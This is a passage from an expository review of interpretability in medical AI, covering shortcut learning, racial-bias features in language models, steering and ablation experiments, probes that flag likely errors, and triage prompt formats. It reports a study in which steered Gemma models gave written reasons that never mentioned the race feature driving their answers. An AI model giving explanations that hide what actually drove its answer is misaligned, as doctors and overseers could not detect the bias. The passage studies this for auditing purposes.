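Lowering the threshold is more practical. Suppose this restores the sensitivity to 90% but reduces the specificity to 86%, producing 1,386 false alarms, 396 more than before. A hospital can test whether the concept scores make up for this loss by helping doctors dismiss at least 396 more false alarms than they would with the original model, without dismissing any more sick patients.

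Inspection by developers is more likely to help, because finding a false rule like the one about asthma once, before release, protects every later patient.

### When the readable model should only audit

The original model should be used for decisions when the readable one misses more patients and doctors have no time to catch them. It should also be used when the named concepts leave out something important, as in the biopsy example, and the original model has access to that information. The readable model can still be useful for auditing, depending on how the developer trained it.

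One option is to train the interpretable model to imitate the original. *AnyBottle* (2026) does this and warns that, if the original relies on a shortcut, a faithful copy may reproduce the shortcut without exposing it. An automated agent names the concepts, so *AnyBottle* also recommends that a person review the names before anyone relies on them for important decisions.

A readable model trained on the real outcomes is a more independent check. The asthma rule was found this way, by a rule learner that wasn't imitating the neural networks but exposed a danger in the data they shared. Such a model can also catch individual errors. In the screening example, it catches five people whom the original misses. If it also flags 290 healthy people whom the original clears, a radiologist would have to review 295 films to find those five, or 59 films for each. A second ordinary network might do equally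 well, so the hospital should test that too, but the readable model has the advantage of showing the radiologist which concept raised the score.

Developers can also look for concepts inside the original model without training a replacement. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* describes an endoscopy model that seemed to use instruments as a sign that an image was normal, but the instrument concept was insignificant under a second concept method. The researchers then pasted instruments into images that had none, and the share of abnormal images the model classified correctly fell from 94.3% to 78.3%.

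## Finding shortcuts and racial bias

The endoscopy model that used instruments as a sign of a normal image had learned a shortcut. Medical data contain many such shortcuts because hospital staff produce the data while caring for patients, and what they do depends on how ill they think each patient is.

A portable scanner's mark on an X-ray is associated with severe illness. If an intensive care unit writes its discharge notes on a different template from the other wards, the headings alone help to predict who will die. Signs of treatment can also become shortcuts. Once a doctor has put a chest drain into a patient with a collapsed lung, every X-ray shows the drain until someone removes it. A model can classify those X-rays correctly by detecting the drain, but it will then miss the untreated patients the hospital needs it to find.

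Race is harder to handle than a scanner mark because some conditions are more common in certain racial groups, so a model that ignored race completely could make new mistakes. But race is irrelevant to many clinical questions, and a model may also have learned stereotypes from its training text.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital or the patient's race

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUROC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined test X-rays.

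A network trained on films from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined films, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. At a third system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the two hospitals apart, which another network did correctly for more than 99.9% of their films.

To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets in which pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals or about ten times as common at one. Networks trained with the tenfold difference did better on new films from the same two hospitals, but not on films from Indiana.

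Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays from outside hospitals, the networks achieved an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists generally consider the task impossible. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65, so these obvious explanations didn't account for the networks' performance. In most cases, the networks predicted race almost as well from one ninth of the film as from the whole film, so a developer can't remove the information by covering part of the picture.

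These networks were trained to predict race, so the result shows that X-rays contain information about race, not that a pneumonia detector uses it. The result also may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of race from heart ultrasound were less accurate, did not generalise well between institutions, and seemed to depend on known confounders.

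### A feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace looked for representations of race in two Gemma 2 language models. They took one MIMIC-III discharge summary for each adult patient who had reported their race as Black or white, and recorded each sparse feature's highest value in the summary. They then trained a linear probe to predict race from these values, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. In both models, the feature with the largest weight responded to the term "African-American". Its activity alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

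The 4.3% of notes that mention race could account for much of this. Suppose a tenth of the patients were Black and all the notes that mention race were theirs. Then 43% of Black patients' notes would state their race, and a feature that detected only those words would reach an AUROC of about 0.715. Recalculating the AUROC using only notes that never mention race would test this explanation.

The excerpts that activated the feature are better evidence that it responds to more than explicit mentions. Some were about preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which are relatively common in Black patients. Others were about cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, so the association isn't unique to Gemma.

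The excerpts don't show whether the word "cocaine" activates the feature by itself. Gemma processes text from left to right, so the feature's activity on that word may depend on whether an earlier line described the patient as Black. Running the same sentence after "white male", and again with no race stated, would test this.

### Steering with the feature

To test whether the feature affects the model's answers, Ahsan and Wallace gave Gemma 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Gemma had to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and give its reasons. They steered by raising the feature $r$ in proportion to the largest activation of any feature:

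$$z'_r = z_r + \alpha z_{\max}$$

They repeated the experiment with features for white patients.

| Model | Change in "yes" answers, Black feature | Change in "yes" answers, white feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +51 points | −1 point |
| Gemma 2 9B | +80 points | +9 points |

The steered 2B model described every patient as Black, and the 9B model described 78% of them as Black.

These alarming numbers don't estimate what happens when a note says that a patient is Black. The researchers chose the strength $\alpha$ on a separate set of 100 summaries by dividing the share of "yes" answers by perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the output is, as scored by another language model. This favored strengths that produced many "yes" answers without garbling the text. They also selected strengths for the white features, so the difference between the two columns is more convincing than the size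 of the numbers in the first. That comparison is still imperfect because the white features came from later layers.

This feature responds to prison and gunshot wounds as well as to race, so raising it may have led the model to represent the patient as violent as well as Black. Ahsan and Wallace describe the experiment as manipulating only race, which is too strong. The experiment does show that the model has a direction that mixes race with violence, and that moving along it changes a clinical judgement.

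### Written reasons that leave race out

Ahsan and Wallace searched the steered models' written reasoning for words such as "Black", "African" and "racial", and found none. In their example, the 2B model originally answered that nothing in the note suggested a risk of belligerence. After steering, it gave the patient's race as African American, answered yes, and cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A doctor who checked those reasons would find no sign that race had influenced the answer.

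Ahsan and Wallace call this reasoning a "chain of thought", but their prompt asked for the answer before the reasons. A model that writes from left to right can't base its answer on reasons it hasn't written yet, so these reasons were after-the-fact justifications. The experiment is good evidence that a hospital can't detect racial bias by asking a model to explain an answer it has already given. It is weaker evidence about models that reason in writing before they answer, although Ahsan and Wallace cite other work that found such reasoning unreliable outside medicine.

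The steering was also artificial. A natural follow-up would be to state the patient's race in the note, find the cases where this changes the answer, and count how often the written reasons mention race.

### Removing the feature

If raising the feature adds bias, ablating it might remove some. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on an easy task, asking the models to invent patients with a given condition. They compared ablation with adding a sentence to the prompt that told the models to avoid demographics based only on stereotypes. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

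| Condition and model | Unchanged model | With ablation | With extra sentence in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| Gestational hypertension (2B) | 85% | 52% | 71% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 73% | 84% |

Ablation did better than prompting each time, but the test favoured ablation because the feature was strongly active on these conditions. The researchers also ran the model on the autoencoder's reconstruction, so reconstruction error may have caused part of the change. Running the model on the full reconstruction without ablation would have shown how much. Lowering the share is also an improvement only until it reaches the real share among patients with the condition.

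For the realistic tasks, the researchers inserted "African-American" or "white" into real summaries of hospital stays, and the model had to judge whether the patient was at risk of a condition. In another task, based on written cases from the Q-Pain dataset, the model decided whether to offer pain relief, which every patient should have received. This time, the researchers ablated all the features they could find for race or ethnicity, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model.

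They measured bias with logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words. The logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" shows how strongly the model favours "yes". The racial gap is this difference for the Black version of a case minus the same difference for the white version:

$$\Delta = (\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})_{\text{Black}} - (\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})_{\text{white}}$$

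If the model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" for the white patient, a gap of 0.15 means a 54% chance of "yes" for the Black patient, and a gap of 0.51 means a 62% chance.

| Task | Model | Racial gap before | Effect of ablation on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | None |
| Risk of gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | Smaller by 0.03 |
| Pain relief | 2B | 0.17 | None |
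| Risk of uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | Smaller by 0.05 |
| Pain relief | 9B | −0.20 | None |

All five gaps were statistically significant before any intervention. The two models were biased in opposite directions on pain relief, with the smaller one more likely to offer it to Black patients.

Ahsan and Wallace also report that ablation changed the yes–no difference by at most 2.9%. This is poor evidence that ablation failed, because even removing the racial gap completely could change the difference by a similar amount. Suppose the difference is 5.00 for a Black patient and 4.85 for a white one. Closing the gap would reduce the first number to 4.85, a change of 3%. The size of the gap is better evidence of failure. It shrank by about a sixth for hypertension, a tenth for fibroids and not at all in the other three tasks. Ablating features in five layers instead of one worked no better.

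Adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tasks. On the cocaine abuse task, it overcorrected, making the model more inclined to answer "yes" for white patients. The feature was useful for finding the bias, but the one-sentence instruction was the better remedy, and a hospital can use such an instruction on a closed model.

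### Whether race is entangled with clinical concepts

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is "perhaps" stored in one place in simple tasks, so that ablating a single feature works, but is more dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts in realistic ones. They don't test this. Dispersal and entanglement are different problems. If race is dispersed, the model has several copies of the information, and removing it requires finding them all. If race is entangled, the same feature carries both race and, for example, hypertension, so ablating that feature damages the model's medical judgement.

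In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. When they asked the model to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, it made most of them female. They then ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model, doubled the activations for the last word, and inserted them at a single middle layer where the model was processing the name of the disease. Every invented patient became male, and in the example they show, little else about the case changed meaningfully.

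Race was harder to localise than gender. Both early and middle layers mattered, and patching a single layer had a weaker effect. Patching 11 neighbouring layers at once worked better. So, at least in this model, race was already spread across layers in the simple task of inventing patients.

The same study may help explain why steering worked so much better than ablation. The researchers took 1,000 summaries of hospital stays for women with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. When they patched in "Black" instead of "White" at a single layer, the share judged to be at risk rose by an average of 8.25 percentage points across four wordings of the question. Stating the patient's race in the prompt produced a difference of 4.3 points. Adding information at one layer can therefore change answers about realistic notes. Removing it at one layer is harder if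 copies survive elsewhere, so dispersal alone would explain why ablation worked less well.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found something closer to entanglement. They trained probes for race on sentences from MIMIC-III notes, using three open models, then looked for units in the last four layers whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe. They interpreted each unit by checking which words it made more likely. Some promoted names of racial groups, and others countries, languages or surnames. One unit in Qwen2.5-7B promoted "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation".

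They also asked the models to guess a patient's race from indirect cues, such as the need for an interpreter. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing the units tied to explicit racial terms eliminated the Asian label in these cases, and about 80% of the new answers were correct. Reversing the units tied to countries and languages left some of the bias in place. Stronger interventions eventually made the models give answers other than the listed races.

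This shows that race is mixed with geography and language. It can't show whether race is mixed with clinical concepts, because Hu and colleagues kept a unit only if its words clearly matched a racial group. A unit for both race and hypertension might well have failed that test. They also studied guesses about race rather than diagnoses or treatment.

There is reason to expect some clinical entanglement. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so measurements that doctors need may carry information about race. But that information can't explain the gaps in the table, because each pair of cases had the same medical content. Entanglement could cause those gaps only if the stated race changed the activity of clinical features.

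Ahsan and Wallace could use their own method to test their explanation that race is entangled with clinical concepts. For each pair of notes, they would list the features whose activity differs between the Black and white versions, then multiply each difference by the feature's effect on the answer. If features for hypertension account for most of the gap in the hypertension task, their explanation is right, and ablating those features should shrink the gap while making the model worse at recognising hypertension. If the gap comes mainly from features for race in other layers, the problem is dispersal. If no features account for it, the autoencoder has probably failed to capture the relevant information. For now, dispersal has more support than entanglement.

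### Suppressing note artefacts during training

A developer who is still training a model can instead remove the shortcut first and let the model learn without it. Mu and Chen (2026) do this in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, with a method called CAST. Their models use discharge notes from MIMIC-IV to predict which intensive care patients will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The data contain 49,832 notes, and about 1,830 of the patients died.

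They used two small language models already trained on MIMIC notes, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 features on 200,000 MIMIC notes.
2. For each feature, they showed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the ten excerpts on which it was most active. Gemini described the feature, put it in a category, and judged whether it was related to mortality.
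3. They repeated this three times. They suppressed a feature only if Gemini called it an artefact of formatting or de-identification every time and never considered it related to mortality. About half of the features that Gemini called an artefact at least once met this standard.
4. They subtracted the suppressed features' contributions at one layer and left the rest of the activations alone.
5. They trained the later layers to predict death with the subtraction in place.

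The suppressed features responded to things like line breaks, list markers, section headings and the blanks that replace patients' names. Anyone repeating the second step should run a model on their own machines to comply with PhysioNet's agreement.

Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary training and with a simpler method that deletes the artefacts from the text before training. The table shows AUROCs for the version with TopK autoencoders. The last two columns are for the older MIMIC-III notes, which the researchers did not use to train the mortality predictor.

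| Model and layer | Ordinary | Cleaned text | CAST | Ordinary, MIMIC-III | CAST, MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.826 | 0.842 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.803 | 0.828 |
| Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.853 |
| Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.843 |

CAST improved the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.026 in three of the four settings. Cleaning the text did almost as well as CAST in the setting with the largest gain, but slightly worse than ordinary training in the other three.

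Other measures are less favourable. With a second type of autoencoder included, there were eight comparisons with ordinary training. The AUROC was significantly better in four, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative when so few patients die, was not significantly better in any. The $F_1$ was significantly better in five when every model used a threshold of 0.5, but in none when each model used its own best threshold. Some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from a shift in the scores, and a hospital could get the same effect by moving the threshold. All the results come from a single random seed.

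A separate experiment better supports the idea behind CAST. Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of artefact features and mortality-related features in ClinicalBERT. Blocking the artefact features improved performance and blocking the mortality-related ones made it worse, so the labels must have distinguished useful features from useless ones to some extent.

CAST has not been tested at a new hospital, which is an important gap for a method that is supposed to remove one hospital's habits. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital, and 120,000 of the notes used to train the autoencoders came from MIMIC-III. Mu and Chen acknowledge this and don't present MIMIC-III as a test of how the model performs at a different hospital.

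CAST can also miss shortcuts that have medical content. One of the features that most raised the predicted risk of death represented palliative care. It is a sensible predictor, but it partly reflects doctors' judgement that the patient is dying, much as an order for blood cultures reflects a suspicion of sepsis. Nothing about it would lead Gemini to label it a formatting artefact. Mu and Chen also warn that features labelled as artefacts may carry demographic information, and recommend checking results for each patient group before any clinical use.

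### An audit with a second hospital

A hospital that wants to check a language model for shortcuts and racial bias could take the following steps. The first two and most of the last three also work on a closed model.

1. Find out how well the suspected shortcuts predict the outcome by themselves. Rank patients using only their ward, note template or hospital, and calculate the AUROC. If it is well above 0.5, report the model's accuracy within each ward and hospital, because the combined figure will be flattering.

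2. Make copies of several hundred real notes that differ only in the patient's stated race, and compare the answers. Include copies with a harmless rewording. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that rewording alone changed about a fifth of two closed models' answers to difficult questions, so a racial difference has to be larger than that kind of noise.

3. If the weights are available, train a probe for race on features from the hospital's own notes, and read the excerpts that activate the most predictive features. Repeat the analysis on notes that don't mention race. Someone should look for associations that the hospital would not have thought to test, like the one with cocaine, and then test them by editing notes as in the second step.

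4. Ablate the suspect features by subtracting only their contribution. As a control, ablate the same number of randomly chosen features with similar activity. Measure the change in the racial gap, not the change in the answer as a whole.

5. Try the cheap remedies on the same notes. For racial bias, this means a sentence in the prompt telling the model not to make assumptions based on race. For templates, it means deleting the headings and boilerplate. An internal edit is worth keeping only if it beats them. Check the direction of any remaining gap, since a prompt can overcorrect.

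6. Count missed cases and false alarms separately for each racial group, before and after the remedy. A gap can close because the model has become worse for everyone. Small groups need caution: with 100 sick patients in a group, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

7. Fix the model, prompt, threshold and any edits, then test them at a hospital whose notes played no part in training the model or choosing the features. Repeat the race swaps there and count the errors for each group again. If the second hospital can't share its notes, its staff can run the test on their own machines and send back only the totals.

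## Using probes to flag likely errors

A hospital audits a model before release and perhaps once a year afterwards, but a monitor checks every case. Suppose the hospital uses a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. Most messages are about prescriptions and appointments, but a few describe symptoms of a stroke or sepsis. While the model drafts a reply, a linear probe can score the message's urgency from the model's activations. If the score is high but the draft tells the patient to wait, a nurse reads the message before anyone sends the reply.

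Probes are well suited to flagging likely errors because they can detect hazards that the model's answers miss. The 98.2% probe in *Interpretability without actionability* did this, although attempts to correct the answers in that study failed. Probes also add almost no computation, since the model already computes the activations they use.

### Building the probe

The team first decides what the probe should predict. A fact about the patient, such as urgency, is fairly easy to label, and the hospital can compare the probe's score with the model's answer. The team can also train a probe to predict whether an answer is wrong. That requires a set of answers with the mistakes marked, and a new version of the model may make different mistakes.

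A team also has to choose which layer to probe. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.3 70B processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. In Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B, the activations at some middle layers collapsed together when the researchers projected them onto a plane, then spread out again in later layers. A probe might still work at those middle layers, because a projection discards most of the information, but the collapse is a reason not to pick the middle layer by default. The exact choice may not matter much, since Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report that the signal for invented answers spans a band of neighbouring layers. A team can try several layers and use validation patients to choose between them.

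Which token to probe depends on when the hospital wants the warning. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes probing before the model generates its answer from probing after it has processed the answer. A probe that runs beforehand can send the message straight to a nurse, but it can't catch mistakes the model makes while writing. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) checked finished text in *Grounding Probes* by averaging the activations over the answer's tokens. They left out the source text's tokens because those are the same whether the answer is faithful or invented.

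Logistic regression is usually enough. In Lee and colleagues' tests on general text, it did at least as well as twelve more complicated designs. The greater danger is that the probe memorises its training examples. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 labelled answers and up to 5,120 activations for each. Without a limit on the probe's flexibility, its AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training answers than on new ones. Compressing the activations to 512 numbers reduced the gap to about 0.01, and a stronger penalty on the weights worked as well.

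Urgent messages are rare, so a hospital may have only a few examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used one to ten positive examples to train probes that detect spam and dishonest answers (*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*). Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of an equally small number, raised the AUROC by about 0.05. Doubling the positives with examples written by a language model also helped, but adding ten or twenty times the original number made the probes worse, probably because they learned the language model's style. Adding many invented stroke messages could easily make a hospital's probe worse in the same way.

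The team should split the data by patient and keep at least one clinic or hospital entirely for testing. It should also run the model at the same numerical precision during training and use. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally mixed precisions, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

### Setting the threshold and reviewing the alerts

Suppose the probe has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the hospital receives 10,000 messages a month. The usefulness of the alerts depends on how many of those messages are urgent.

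| | 6% urgent | 1% urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 600 | 100 |
| Urgent messages flagged | 570 | 95 |
| Urgent messages missed | 30 | 5 |
| Other messages flagged | 470 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 55% | 16% |

The probe is equally good in both columns. If 1% of cases are urgent, it would need a specificity of 99.2% to make 55% of its alerts right again. Research test sets are commonly made up of nearly half emergencies, and on such a set about 94% of its alerts would be right. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a similar effect. At a threshold of 0.5, their best probe had an $F_1$ of 0.763 on a test set in which 35% of the answers contained unsupported content, but about 0.40 on answers from two models that produced such content only about 10% of the time.

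The table also overstates how well the probe would work as a monitor for the model's mistakes. If the model already recognises half of the 600 urgent messages, the nurse needs alerts only for the other 300. The probe would flag 285 of them and raise the same 470 false alarms, so 38% of the alerts would be correct. This assumes the probe does as well on the messages the model misses as on the others, though the missed ones are probably harder.

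The hospital should therefore set the threshold using a realistic mix of messages, based on how many alerts its staff can review properly. When 1% of messages are urgent, the probe produces about 20 alerts a day, of which three are correct. A nurse could read all 20 messages, but might stop taking the alerts seriously after a few weeks. The reviewer also needs the authority to act, for example by phoning the patient. For a drafted X-ray report, the natural reviewer is the radiologist who is already reading the film, and a highlighted sentence would be more useful than a score for the whole report.

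Missed cases are hard to find by spot checks. In the 1% column, only five of the 9,410 unflagged messages are urgent, so a random sample of 200 would probably contain none. Checking which patients went to an emergency department within a few days of writing would work better.

### Source, length and keywords

Probes can learn shortcuts too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a serious risk because activations contain so many numbers, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that accurate probes often rely heavily on shortcuts.

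The best medical example is Tayebi Arasteh (2026), *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, which tested whether models represent how strong the evidence for a claim is. He collected 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources and converted the evidence grades, available for 20,611 of them, to a four-level scale from high to very low. He then trained probes on the last token of each claim in 22 open models. Averaged over the four grades, the median AUROC was 0.718. When he asked the models to state the grade, their answers barely correlated with the true grade.

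The text's source was one confound. Almost all the "very low" claims came from a database of trial reports, while many of the "high" ones came from a list of practices that later trials had overturned. A probe could therefore learn to recognise each source's style. One control is to test the probes within a single source, where the median AUROC fell to 0.599. Another is to test them on a source that wasn't in their training data. When trained on two grading systems and tested on a third, the probes scored 0.520, no better than guessing.

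Length can be an even stronger cue. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested six models on 856 chest X-rays and found that answer length alone predicted invented findings with an AUROC of up to 0.908. Longer answers have more room for mistakes, so a probe that measured only length would score highly. Researchers can control for this by training a classifier on length alone and then comparing answers of similar length. The evidence probes passed the first part of this test, beating a classifier based on length, hedging words and word frequency by 0.113.

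The probes failed the test for keywords. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim had an AUROC of 0.789, higher than the probe for any of the 22 models. Adding the activations to this classifier made it worse. Sparse features have the same problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined 40 features of Gemma 2 2B that seemed to represent reasoning. None of them did, and 36 clearly tracked confounds such as formal sentence structure or specialist vocabulary.

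Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that the signal is largely lexical, but still concludes that the models contain information about evidence strength that they don't express. His comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. About 96% of the graded claims came from the trial database, and he graded those by how each trial's risk of bias ranked within the collection. That ranking can't be inferred from the one sentence about a trial's result that a model receives.

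The probes were also less accurate than giving the same answer every time. They chose the right grade 47% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random guessing and 48.5% from always answering "low". A simpler probe that flagged weakly supported claims had a median accuracy of 70.6%, while flagging every claim would have scored 72.9%. The word classifier is a better choice for a hospital that wants such a flag, and it also works on text from closed models.

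### Side effects of drugs

In *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025) tested whether a drug's name is enough to predict its side effects. They used 399 pairs, each matching a drug with one possible harm (kidney injury, liver injury, heart attack or gastrointestinal bleeding). Good evidence showed that the drug caused the harm in 165 pairs, and no evidence suggested it in the rest. They ran the names through Gemma 2 9B, took each sparse feature's highest value, and trained a probe for each harm on these values. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.902 for liver injury to 0.963 for bleeding.

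Asking Gemma directly whether a drug causes the harm worked significantly worse than the probes for three of the four harms, though the researchers had made little effort to improve the question. A small neural network trained on the original activations did about as well as the probes on sparse features. Sparse features were supposed to be easier for people to interpret, but only 46.6% of those the probes used were even somewhat related to science. One feature in the kidney probe responded to footwear and ankles. Chance seems a more likely explanation than the link to mobility or circulation that Berkowitz and colleagues suggest, because the probe was trained on only about 100 drugs, with 131,072 features available.

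Keywords could explain part of this result too. Drugs of the same class often have similar names and similar side effects, so a probe trained on ibuprofen might get ketoprofen right from its last few letters. Holding out whole classes of drugs from training would show whether the probe has learned more than that. Until someone does this, the study only weakly supports using probes to predict the side effects of a new kind of drug.

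### Invented content in reports and summaries

*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) used probes to detect hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a model) in medical question answering and reported AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86 for four open models. A few hundred randomly chosen units carried nearly all of the signal, so the signal doesn't seem to depend on a small group of special units.

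Hardy, Kim and colleagues (2024) built *ReXTrust*, a detector that scores how likely each finding in a radiology report is to be invented, so a radiologist could see which sentence to check. The medical model MedVersa wrote reports on chest X-rays, and the researchers split each report into single findings. They trained a small attention network on activations from one layer of MedVersa, using data from 231 patients, and tested it on 58 others. They counted a finding as invented if GPT-4o judged that the radiologist's report did not fully support it.

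| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ReXTrust | 0.875 |
| ReXTrust, simpler version that scores each token separately | 0.868 |
| RadFlag, which compares several generated versions of a report | 0.800 |
| The model's uncertainty about each token | 0.736 |

The detector did slightly better (0.896) on findings that would need clinical action. But its performance varied widely between conditions, even when the researchers counted only its most confident scores. The $F_1$ was 0.91 for findings that mention pneumonia, 0.62 for pneumothorax and 0.58 for tubes. The weak result for pneumothorax is a problem because a false report of one can lead to an unnecessary emergency procedure.

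The labels can also be wrong. If a radiologist leaves out an old surgical clip and MedVersa correctly mentions it, the finding counts as invented. Some of the probe's score may also come from the wording of findings, since "no pneumothorax" is true of most patients. None of the five rival methods used only the words or length of a finding, so the comparison doesn't rule this out.

For closed models, *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. *UniVRSE* (2025) extends this approach to whole reports by splitting them into single claims and turning each claim into a question. Generating repeated answers takes extra time and money, and it won't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

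Rathmayr and colleagues offer another way to use a probe when a model's weights are closed. Their probe uses the activations of a second, open model as it processes the source, the question and the finished answer. On general text, the probe's AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 with four different open models. Asking those same models whether the answer was supported gave only 0.418 to 0.728. The probe did worst on summaries, the task closest to writing a discharge summary, with an AUROC of 0.770 to 0.838. Its software also shortens inputs to 4,096 tokens by removing text from the end, where the answer is. A hospital would have to change that, because many patients' records are longer.

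Recent work on discharge summaries mostly looks for errors by comparing texts instead of using activations. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) checks a summary against its source and has the model revise unsupported statements, such as "leg ultrasound negative" when the record mentions no ultrasound. *CuraView* (2026) applied a text-based detector to a medical model's summaries for 25 patients. The detector flagged 45 of 154 sentences, 38 of them as invented facts, but no doctor checked the flags. A probe for discharge summaries would need to do better than these detectors, which already work on closed models.

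### Triage answers as letters and as free text

A monitor that compares a probe with the model's answer also depends on how the hospital asks for the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Their prompts required the model to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five models that were at the frontier in March 2026. They wrote 17 scenarios and presented them both as exam questions and as messages a patient might type. In a separate test, they gave each model an asthma emergency 25 times with lettered options and 25 times without, keeping the clinical content the same.

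| Model | All scenarios, exam | All scenarios, patient message | Asthma, letter | Asthma, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 4/25 | 25/25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.5% | 71.2% | 25/25 | 25/25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 72.4% | 25/25 | 25/25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.5% | 66.8% | 6/25 | 25/25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 71.8% | 0/25 | 25/25 |

Apart from the dramatic asthma result, the table doesn't fit well with the researchers' claim that the lettered format is the dominant cause of failure. The two Claude models gained the most from patient-style messages, although the lettered format didn't hurt their performance in the asthma test. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the right letter for asthma, but it gained nothing overall from patient-style messages.

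Wording matters too. When the team used Ramaswamy and colleagues' exact prompts for asthma and for a dangerous complication of diabetes, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care all 32 times and Claude Opus 4.6 only 16 times. The test is good evidence that 51.6% is not a stable estimate of how often such models fail, but it doesn't show that capability is irrelevant.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then used their 60 triage vignettes to study where the format has its effect inside three open models. The lettered version added 50 to 60 tokens of instructions after the patient's message. Its options ranged from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department, and the emergency department was an accepted answer for 28 vignettes. They trained probes to pick out those 28, using sparse features from either the whole vignette or the last token before the answer. They tested the probes on each vignette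 after training on the other 59.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, letter | 55.0% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy, free text | 71.7% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| Probe AUROC on vignette, letter | 0.954 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Probe AUROC on vignette, free text | 0.962 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Probe AUROC at last token, letter | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.525 |
| Probe AUROC at last token, free text | 0.879 | 0.796 | 0.485 |

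Multiple choice lowered the small Gemma model's accuracy relative to free text and raised the larger one's. Both differences were statistically significant, unlike Qwen's. In 13 of the 14 cases that the small model got right only in free text, its multiple-choice answer was B, a doctor's visit within a few weeks, when the patient needed to be seen within 24 to 48 hours. Changing which letter went with which option raised its multiple-choice accuracy to 69.8%, almost as high as in free text.

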